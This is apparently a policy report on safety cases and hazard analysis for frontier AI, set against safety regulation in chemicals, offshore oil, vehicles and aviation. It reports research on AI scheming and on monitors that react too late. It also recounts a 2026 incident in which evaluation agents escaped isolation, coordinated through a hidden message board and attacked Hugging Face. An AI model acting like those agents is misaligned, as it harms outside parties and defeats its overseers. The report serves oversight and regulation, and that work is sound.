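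In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI answered part of Khlaaf and West's criticism before it appeared. They define a safety case in the traditional way but maintain that the context of use it covers can be broad. In their sketch of one, anyone with a free account can use the model, an AI assistant reports suspicious activity to staff, and the argument allows for a year of improvements in tools and prompting. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

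Safety cases also address the objection that companies only check themselves against their own rules. In a safety case, a developer must justify its framework as well as show that it followed it, so it has to explain why a model below its capability thresholds is safe enough. SB 53 does not require that explanation. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways already require safety cases before they grant a licence, and Buhl and colleagues think the approach suits AI because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules.

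Their sketch sets a sample limit of one chance in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The supporting evidence is tests of dangerous capabilities, red-team reports, expert opinion and forecasts. A developer could use these to argue that a model is probably too weak to cause such an event, but they do not establish a probability as low as one in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use looser goals, with capability thresholds in place of measured risk. They advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. They also concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

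Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others have since tried to fill in the arguments. The institute's templates include one for arguing that a model cannot carry out certain cyberattacks and another for arguing that the developer's controls would contain a model that tried to cause harm. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, welcome the rigour of this work but find that it mostly begins when the model is finished. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. The York researchers want safety cases for AI to cover earlier choices too, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data.

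The criticism applies less strongly to Buhl and colleagues than to some later work, because they recommend that developers begin the safety case during design and keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues briefly acknowledge this. Even so, nearly all the evidence in Buhl and colleagues' sketch concerns the finished model.

Safety engineers disagree about how to challenge a safety case. In 2025 McDermid, Jia and Habli saw considerable merit in asking a red team to write an opposing "risk case", which regulators would read alongside the developer's argument. A year later Habli joined Feakins and Morgan in objecting that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases.

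Feakins and colleagues also suggest that developers' capability levels could develop into something like SILs, with industry standards for each hazard. They cite work by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. That work cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. On the IEC 61508 scale, a tenfold reduction would only just reach SIL 1. But the rate comes from tests designed to provoke scheming, and nobody knows how it relates to the rate in use. Engineers have also long had reservations about SILs.

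### Whether software can have a failure probability

Khlaaf and West, and Levy and Perl, want public bodies to set numerical thresholds for AI. Others doubt that such numbers mean much for software. Leveson and Thomas's *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) argues that certifiers still use methods from 40 to 60 years ago, when engineers built systems mainly from mechanical and electrical parts. Those methods combine the failure probabilities of the parts. Leveson and Thomas object, as in their handbook, that nobody can calculate such probabilities for software or its human supervisors. They add that software links parts that the calculation treats as independent.

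They reject software integrity levels for a related reason. A higher level makes developers check the code more rigorously against its requirements, but most software-related accidents come from incorrect requirements.

Part of the reply is that the randomness comes from a program's inputs. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is simply correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so its errors appear at random and have a rate, even if nobody can measure that rate when it is extremely low. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are fairly modest. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Ashmore worries that engineers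 who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk that measurement would have revealed.

In the procedure Levy and Perl propose for AI, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, so the value judgement stays with the authority, as Starr wanted. Testers then make many small random changes to an input and estimate how often the model gives a wrong answer, without seeing inside the model. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact failure rate, the estimates were within 1% of it. The method assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve, which is not always true of language models given text with typing errors. It also does not cover deliberate attacks.

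The two sides are partly measuring different things. If the pharmacy measures how often its chatbot departs from its flawed specification, the rate could be zero and Leveson and Thomas's objection would still apply in full. If it instead measures how often a customer sees a dose that is dangerous for the person about to take it, the rate would also reflect mistakes in the specification. But the pharmacy could get that rate only by studying real conversations, and it would have to measure it again after changing the page, the model or the pharmacist's hours.

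Leveson and Thomas would put the effort into finding such mistakes before anyone builds the page. They do not say how a regulator should decide whether the remaining risk is small enough, and they list new approaches to certification as a subject that needs research.

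## What hazard analyses of AI deployments have found

Researchers have begun to apply STPA and related methods to AI systems. Most have studied a system still in development, an invented one, or a company reconstructed from public documents, so their results mainly list what could go wrong, with little evidence of how often it does.

### Medical and creative tools

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems that differ in the kind of model they use and in how much people control it. In the Netherlands, developers were building a tool that warns clinicians when a premature baby may be developing sepsis and leaves the decision to them. A Canadian team was developing a program that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without anyone approving each dose. In the third case, artists used image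 generators to draw storyboards for videos.

The researchers had uneven access to these systems. For the sepsis tool, the lead author met the developers once and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin program, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, the researchers conducted eight interviews and held a workshop with 15 participants.

The sepsis case shows most clearly how the method finds hazards that an accuracy test misses. The tool only advises clinicians if they may ignore its alert, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the tool in effect controls part of their work, and a false alarm has different consequences. The model's accuracy score would be the same under both policies. A physician who doesn't understand why the alarm sounded might also order the wrong test, even if the model performed as well as its developers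 expected.

Other hazards came from how companies organise development. Teams that build models often use data that another group collected for its own purposes, and have no regular way to report problems to that group. In the image case, the analyst who sets safety requirements might not have time to review the data before launch. Rismani and colleagues also identified losses that arise when retraining, an update or a new use changes a model's abilities faster than the company changes its safeguards. They think engineers who use STPA on conventional machines rarely consider this, because those machines' abilities stay fixed.

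*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to safety-critical systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as the insulin program. STPA's steps fit parts that engineers designed, but analysts have to reinterpret those steps when the system has learned its own rules for acting.

Rismani and colleagues analysed only three cases, and none involved an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself. The lead author did each analysis and the co-authors reviewed it. The team acknowledges that an analyst's values affect the result, and suggests that several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists. The team did not follow patients or artists to see whether the hazards occurred.

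### A checklist for loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of AI-specific causes that analysts can consult when they write loss scenarios. The table is based on a simple arrangement in which people operate a process that contains an AI model, and it lists ways AI could undermine each part of that arrangement.

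Some of the causes lie in the model, which may obey commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals. Others lie in the people and institutions around it. Regulators may not have set limits in time, a company that depends on a valuable AI may deploy it with too few constraints, and operators may be too slow to keep up with it.

The researchers tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats. They found it easy to use, and many of its rows applied. This is weak evidence of its value, because they tested their own table on a case they had invented. They left out several important situations, including groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, malicious people, and the managers and regulators above the operators. They also did not compare STPA with other methods.

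Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than its operators. They suggest that if analysts cannot draw any workable control structure, the attempt may at least persuade designers not to build the system.

### A developer's own coding agents

The most detailed of these studies, by Carlucci and colleagues, examined a generic frontier developer that uses coding agents on its own software. Without inside access to any developer, they compiled a description of such a company from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies' system cards and risk reports, and the law.

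The description includes substantial safeguards. The company protects its model weights, monitors its agents automatically, has people review code before adding it to shared software, restricts what at least some agents can reach, and gives staff ways to report concerns. The researchers asked which risks would remain, using three methods:

- STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) checks a written plan for a system to see whether each control has someone in charge and the feedback that person needs.
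- STPA looks for unsafe control actions and the scenarios that could lead to them.
- FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for ways in which ordinary variation in everyday work could add up to a hazard even though nothing fails.

The hazard analyses did not estimate probabilities. Nobody has yet recorded a catastrophic loss of control over AI, so there is no past rate to start from.

#### Duties without an owner

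For the STECA analysis, the researchers built a control model with 21 rows, each recording who acts, what they do, what their action affects and how they learn the result. They found about 50 points where the published documents were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents cover monitoring, code review and security fairly thoroughly, and the gaps there mostly concern numbers, such as whether a human review about 30 minutes after the agent's work is soon enough. They give much less detail about who sets policy and who can change course.

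The table shows the four duties for which the researchers could not find a named owner, and two decisions that do have one.

| Duty or decision | Named owner | Stated source of feedback | Tied to SB 53 in the study's control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on what the AI may access | None | None | No |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | None | None | Yes |
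| Pause or restrict a model if confidence in it falls | None | None | No |
| Report incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself | Yes |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None | No |
| Decide on capability levels, training and scope of deployment | Executive safety officer | None | No |

Carlucci and colleagues say that a duty may have an owner inside the company even if the framework doesn't name one. SB 53 does not specify any roles, so a framework can comply without naming the employee responsible. But regulators and the public cannot tell from such a framework whether a duty has an owner. This matters most for the two duties that the law requires. A company could close this part of the gap by naming the responsible role publicly.

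The missing feedback may be harder to fix. The safety officer can let staff use a model before its audit is complete, but the documents don't show what information the officer must see first. If that information is incomplete, the officer could make a reasonable decision that turns out to be dangerous.

The researchers also found that the documents name someone who can widen the use of a model before its audit, but no one with the matching power to narrow it. However, the control model lets the safety officer restrict deployment when deciding on scale, which limits this finding. The clearer gap is that the documents name no one to pull back a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

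The automatic controls have a similar gap. The documents describe access limits, lists of permitted commands, tests that flag risky code changes, and restricted environments for agents, but the researchers could not find who writes and updates the rules these controls apply. Reviewers check each software change separately, so they might not notice that a long series of permitted exceptions has greatly weakened the rules.

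#### Interventions that come too late

For the STPA, the researchers reduced the company to three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent) with seven commands between them. They identified 22 unsafe control actions. A language model then generated about 250 scenarios that could explain these actions, and a separate instance of the model grouped the scenarios into 35 types.

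One unsafe control action is shutting an agent down only after it has done harm. Suppose an agent adds a change to a company's software every five minutes. A reviewer sees an alert about the first harmful change after 30 minutes, then needs another 20 minutes to get permission to stop the agent. By then the agent has made ten more changes, and automated tools may have passed some of them to other programs. The alert was correct and the shutdown worked, but both came too late.

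The researchers derive a constraint from this hazard: oversight must be faster than any AI action that matters for safety. Otherwise, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. Testing the model would not reveal this need, because the delay depends on staffing and on who has to give permission.

In several of the scenarios, people have the right information and still don't act. Each team may assume that another is dealing with the problem. Staff who have seen many harmless alerts may stop taking them seriously, and an employee may hesitate to halt a project because of the personal consequences.

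#### Controls that drift

The FRAM analysis covers a company whose controls start out well designed. The same policies govern the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring. Over months, staff grant more exceptions to access rules, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the agent writes more code. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, so the safeguards weaken together, much as in the common-cause failures that concern certifiers.

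Replacing the model can produce the same result suddenly, because the company has tuned its monitoring to the old model's behaviour and the new one may be more capable or make different mistakes. The analysis of Nolla's acne service raised the same concern about installing a new version while keeping the lighter review.

The researchers also say that reviewers usually receive the agent's explanation along with its code, so they may confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code for themselves. They add that as the agent writes more of the company's software and tests, its own earlier work becomes the standard for judging its later work.

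These patterns are plausible, but the study does not show that they are happening at any company. FRAM is meant for analysts who can watch people work, and Carlucci and colleagues worked only from published accounts of how the work is supposed to be done. In FRAM, variation comes from people and machines doing their best, so the method doesn't cover an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid oversight. The researchers discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

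#### What the study leaves open

The researchers do not rank their findings because they lacked data on how often such problems occur and how bad they would be. They recommend that developers repeat the analysis with internal records. They also acknowledge that another team might get different results, as is usual with such methods.

Language models helped with all three analyses, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that this can skew which scenarios get considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines this problem by applying STPA to tools that use language models for hazard analysis. The controllers in its analysis include the model, the software that validates the model's output and the engineer on call. The paper presents the cost of STPA as the main obstacle to its wider use, so analysts will be strongly tempted to hand the work to such tools.

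A regulator would have another reason for caution, because the study defines losses from the developer's point of view. Its six losses are intellectual property, ethical standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing and control over the company's own systems. The list omits deaths among the public, which the researchers treat as losses to society, a separate, higher-level system. They kept the two systems apart to make the analysis manageable. A company could follow the same procedure carefully and still give little attention to people outside the company.

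### The break-in at Hugging Face

A serious incident in July 2026 provides a partial check on these ideas. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to one of the hacking evaluations, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.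 The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or its significance. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

These events raise questions about the organisation that a test of the model would not answer:

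- Who had the authority to stop an evaluation, and what would have obliged them to use it?
- How should one team's observation reach the people who approve a restart?
- Which of the safeguards on OpenAI's products should also apply to its internal tests?

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these evaluations. It has since extended this monitoring and is writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes address the kinds of gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in published documents, though their study covered agents that write a company's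 software, not hacking evaluations.

OpenAI also made one of the few measurements that bear directly on the engineers' argument. After the incident, it tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking benchmark. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products reduced this behaviour, in some cases by 100-fold or more. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary in its technical report, but they suggest that the same model can be much more or less dangerous depending on the instructions and software around it.

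Closer study of the model could also have given a warning. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the computing environment had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had rewarded them. Hazard analysis of the evaluation process would have had to be combined with that evidence.

The missed warnings probably look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. An investigator who knows about the attack can pick out the observation in May and the alert in June, but the staff on call had to judge the alert without knowing what would follow. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and is still reviewing how it handled them. METR's investigation can't resolve the question, because it concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation. The account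 of what staff knew therefore comes from the company itself.

Almost any accident can also be described afterwards as a failure of feedback, so it is more useful to ask whether an analysis finished before the evaluations began would have changed what people did. The staff on call in June already knew that the alert came from an evaluation and that agents were using the message board. A list of hazards would have helped them only if it had led OpenAI to adopt a rule for when to stop.

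### Whether hazard analysis prevents more harm

The studies provide good evidence for the modest claim that hazard analysis covers issues that model tests leave out. For example, an alert model's accuracy score is the same whether or not a hospital requires its physicians to follow the alerts. Tests of a coding agent's abilities do not show who is allowed to withdraw it or how long that person would take to act.

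None of the studies compares the two approaches on outcomes, such as how many accidents each prevented or how many hazards each caught before harm occurred. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that all three of their methods produced findings that analysis of the model alone would have missed. They did not run model tests on the same company, so this conclusion rests on the kind of problem they found. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that fixing those problems would prevent more harm than putting the same effort into better model tests.

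In a 2025 study, Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert hidden weaknesses into a company's software. According to Barrett and colleagues, he found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This is the closest study to a comparison of hazard analysis with model tests, but it compares only two ways of listing hazards and doesn't show whether either list would have prevented an accident.

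The evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Sean Fillingham worked on both the 2025 loss-of-control checklist and the 2026 study of coding agents, and both teams thanked Mylius for his help. Dobbe, one of the main critics of model-centred safety work, co-wrote the study of medical and creative tools. This does not make the findings wrong, but they would be more persuasive if people with no stake in the method replicated them.

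Before deploying a system, a developer could run a fairer test by giving two teams the same budget, one to carry out a hazard analysis and the other to test the model. Independent judges could later compare both sets of warnings with the incidents that occurred. They would have to account for the length of each list, since a list of 250 scenarios is likely to contain something that resembles almost any accident. They should count a warning only if it was specific enough for the developer to have acted on it.

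## Existing laws that require analysis of the whole operation

Laws in several industries require companies to study how their equipment, software, staff and procedures could combine to cause an accident, and to repeat the study when any of these change. Some of these laws date from the early 1990s, so they offer some evidence of what happens when hazard analysis becomes compulsory. The table compares four of them with the nearest equivalent for AI, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply.

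| Regime | Duty holder | Who reviews the analysis | What triggers a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants | Employer | The employer's own auditors; government inspectors if they visit | Most changes to the process; five years at most |
| British offshore installations | Operator, or owner of a mobile rig | Regulator, which must accept it before work starts | Material changes; a regulator's order; five years at most |
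| Automated vehicles under UN regulations | Manufacturer | National approval authority | Changes to the system; problems found in use |
| US airliners | Manufacturer | FAA | Each significant design change |
| EU high-risk AI systems | Provider | Usually the provider itself | Substantial modification; evidence from use |

### Chemical plants in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety management rule in 1992, after an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The current rule, published in the eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, applies to any process that holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. The threshold for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, is 250 pounds. The rule sets few engineering requirements. The Virginia Department of Labor and Industry's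 *Program Directive 12249* (2023) says it emphasises "the application of management controls".

The employer first compiles information about the chemicals, technology and equipment, including the safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure. A team then analyses the process. It must include an employee who knows that process and someone who knows the analysis method. The rule lists HAZOP, fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis and some simpler methods. STPA isn't listed, but the rule allows "an appropriate equivalent methodology". Whichever method it uses, the team must consider how the controls relate to one another, what happens if they fail, where the plant's buildings are, and human factors.

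Suppose a plant wants to run a reactor hotter to increase output. Before the change, managers must set out its technical basis, its effect on safety, the new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. They must then train the operators and update the stated limits. If the change is big enough to alter those limits, they must also carry out a safety review before starting up. Even if nothing changes, a team must revalidate the analysis at least every five years. If an event could reasonably have become a catastrophic release, the employer must start investigating it within 48 hours.

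The rule exempts a replacement part from review if it meets the original design specification. This avoids unnecessary paperwork for valves and pumps, but it assumes that the specification contains everything that matters for safety. The Mars Polar Lander's software met a specification that left out something important to safety. The list of changes that need a review also doesn't mention staff cuts, which played a large part in Leveson's account of Bhopal.

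No regulator has to approve the analysis. Every three years the employer certifies that it has checked its own compliance, and its staff may do the audit. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. All the dead were in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit for contractors working elsewhere on the site. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had a procedure for reviewing where trailers went, but staff had not finished the review for one trailer when people moved into it, and they had placed others without any review. The Board also found that OSHA had made few thorough planned inspections under the rule.

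A list of chemicals leaves gaps too. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. Ammonium nitrate is not on the rule's list, and the rule does not apply to retail facilities.

### Offshore installations in Britain

On 6 July 1988 a gas leak started a fire that destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. During the day, workers had removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and fitted a metal plate in its place. They recorded this on one permit. A separate permit covered the pump's planned overhaul, which had not begun. That night the other pump stopped. The night crew knew about the overhaul but not about the missing valve, so they started the first pump, and gas escaped around the plate.

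Other parts of the operation then made the accident worse. The platform's walls could resist fire but not an explosion. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Two neighbouring platforms went on pumping into the shared pipelines after the first explosion. Many of the dead had gathered in the accommodation block, which filled with smoke while they waited for an evacuation that never came.

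Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators should have to present a safety case for each installation. Ministers made the first regulations in 1992, and the current ones are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. Under them, the duty holder is the operator of a production platform, or the owner of an installation that does not produce oil or gas, such as a mobile drilling rig.

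The duty holder must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, that it controls the risks, and that its management system and audits are adequate. It may not operate until the regulators accept the case, and must then follow the procedures the case describes. It must get fresh acceptance for any material change and review the whole case at least every five years or when the regulators tell it to. An independent specialist checks the equipment on which safety depends, and the company must consult its workers' safety representatives. The 2015 Regulations also make company officers responsible for ensuring "on a continuous basis" that the accident prevention policy is working.

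No fire or explosion on a British installation has since killed a comparable number of people. The regime did not prevent a well on the Elgin platform from leaking gas for weeks in 2012, but the gas did not ignite, and all 238 people aboard left without injury.

### Automated vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It took effect in January 2021, and a United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. The manufacturer must show a national approval authority that the system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning it is no riskier than a competent and careful human driver.

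*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the manufacturer to base its safety approach for the whole vehicle on a hazard analysis. For the automated system, the approach "may be based on" failure modes and effects analysis, fault tree analysis and STPA, "or any similar process", so the manufacturer can use STPA but doesn't have to.

The required content matters more than the choice of method. The authority must confirm that the analysis covers interactions with the brakes and steering, foreseeable misuse, and mistakes such as a driver overriding the system by accident. The analysis must also cover dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as fog hiding an obstacle or the system misjudging how other road users will react. The manufacturer must keep the detailed analysis available for inspection for ten years after production ends, and must report critical incidents once the cars are on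 the road.

The authority checks only a sample of hazards. It follows the reasoning from each one into the design and confirms that the manufacturer works the way its documents describe. It also simulates a fault in at least one unit, but the regulation directs it not to test several faults at once, so finding common-cause failures depends on the manufacturer's own analysis. Few manufacturers have sold vehicles approved under the regulation, so there is too little accident data to evaluate it.

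STPA can produce usable requirements for such systems. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, published a study of automated lane centring that combined STPA with two older methods and arrived at 5 safety goals for the vehicle. The STPA also yielded 47 functional safety requirements and 26 further requirements.

#### The global regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted broader rules for vehicles that can do all the driving within stated operating limits. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Japan and the EU's members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which must each decide whether to adopt it into law.

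The binding text is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice, the Secretary-General received it on 28 July, and it counts as adopted after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. China has its own mandatory national standard, which will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules.

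Under the UN texts, a manufacturer must

- run an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, which also reaches its suppliers
- submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads
- monitor the vehicles in service, report critical events promptly and send safety data every year

Reportable events include collisions, cyberattacks, emergency manoeuvres and any driving outside the operating limits. The texts also assume that the software will not keep learning on the road in ways that change how it drives, so the system in use should be the one the authority assessed until the manufacturer updates it. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group, said the drafts relied more on these three duties than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

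The safety target is again a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply that standard, and presumes no single approach to be better than another. Governments have therefore chosen the standard, but manufacturers will do much of the work of quantifying it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not definitive validation of the technology.

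### American airliners after the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers already analysed whole aircraft before two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents began with a bad reading from one of the aircraft's two nose-angle sensors.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser and bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing's analysts considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but they assumed that pilots would see the stabiliser moving and correct it within seconds. On that assumption, a mistaken activation would not be catastrophic, so the design did not need a second sensor.

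Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but didn't simulate the other effects of a failed sensor. In the real flights, the bad reading also set off the stall warning, which shook the control column, and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Pilots had to work out which of several alarms to believe. When they corrected the nose, MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew didn't know it existed. The second crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but could not move it by hand because the air loads were too great.

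The analysis relied on the pilots as the safeguard against a faulty sensor, but in the cockpit the same fault activated the software and made the pilots slower to understand what was happening. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For each significant design change, a manufacturer must now assess how an error or failure would affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. It must update the assessment after later significant changes and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. The Act also limits the FAA's long-standing practice of delegating some of its checks to the manufacturer's employees. Before delegating checks on critical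 design features, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour.

The early record is mixed. The Act required an expert panel to review Boeing and other manufacturers, and in February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees over safety. A month earlier, a plug filling an unused doorway had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. Better analysis of the design might not have caught this manufacturing error. The Act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need modern crew alerting systems, but in December 2022 Congress exempted two MAX models awaiting approval and required other safety improvements in exchange.

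### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act's risk management duty applies to AI in listed uses, such as sorting job applicants, judging creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients, and to AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name.

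The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of what it learns after release. It must also consider what knowledge and training users are likely to have, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a hiring tool, the risks could include a hurried recruiter rejecting everyone the tool ranks low.

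However, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, not every risk in the operation. If an employer gives one recruiter 5,000 applications to check in a day, the provider can warn against it but cannot hire more recruiters. The Act separately requires the employer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it, but it does not require anyone to analyze the provider's and employer's parts together.

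The provider checks its own compliance for most listed uses. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

These duties have not taken effect, so they have no track record yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will begin on 2 August 2028.

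### Whether such laws reduce accidents

Accident counts are weak evidence that these laws reduce accidents. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs a chemical safety programme that parallels OSHA's and covers many of the same plants. It counted about 150 reportable accidents a year between 2004 and 2013, and about 100 a year between 2016 and 2020. The fall is encouraging, but the programme was already in place when the count began, so the figures can't show what would have happened without it.

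Governments also tend to pass these laws straight after a disaster. Because disasters are rare, the next few years will usually look better whether or not the law works. Other changes arrive at the same time. After Piper Alpha, for example, Britain required emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines in 1989, three years before the first safety case regulations. Those valves address one of the main reasons the fire grew, so they probably account for some of the later improvement.

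There is therefore still little empirical evidence for safety cases in any industry, as Buhl and colleagues concede. The accident investigations reveal more about how these regimes fail. At Texas City, the company had the right procedure and did not follow it. Boeing's analysis was thorough in form but relied on an assumption about human behavior that nobody had tested realistically. The loss of a British military aircraft shows a third kind of failure, in which the analysis is done mainly to confirm what everyone already believes.

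### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, run back along the aircraft and reached a duct carrying very hot air.

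The hazard had built up over more than a decade. The original 1960s design included a duct that carried hot air between the engines. Engineers connected another hot-air duct to it in 1979 for a new cooling system, and added in-flight refuelling equipment in 1982, during the Falklands War. Together, these changes meant that fuel could leak next to a source of ignition in a bay with no fire detection or suppression.

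Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence had a safety case prepared for the Nimrod, which should have found this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, yet let its customer believe it had finished the task. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team managed the project badly and accepted the safety case.

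Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for a fatal flaw, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, during which financial targets had drawn attention away from airworthiness.

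There had been a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely. Owners who treated the safety case as a working document would have revised it in response. The ministry could have learned from the event, but it did not ask what else in the aircraft a failed or exposed duct might reach.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, written mainly by the people who operate the equipment, and focused on its worst hazards. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the teams that buy and maintain the aircraft. A more drastic answer is to abandon safety cases, since a document written to argue that a system is safe encourages its writers to look for supporting evidence.

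## What a frontier AI law built on hazard analysis would require

No frontier AI law yet requires a developer to analyse the hazards of a whole operation. The law sketched here combines the critics' proposals with duties that regulators already impose on oil platforms, chemical plants and vehicles. None of the critics has drafted a statute, so the combination and most of the details are inference.

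The main example is the coding agent that a large developer runs on its own software. The developer both builds the model and operates the agent, so one company can be responsible for the whole system. When a customer such as the pharmacy runs the system, the duties have to be divided between the customer and the developer, which is harder.

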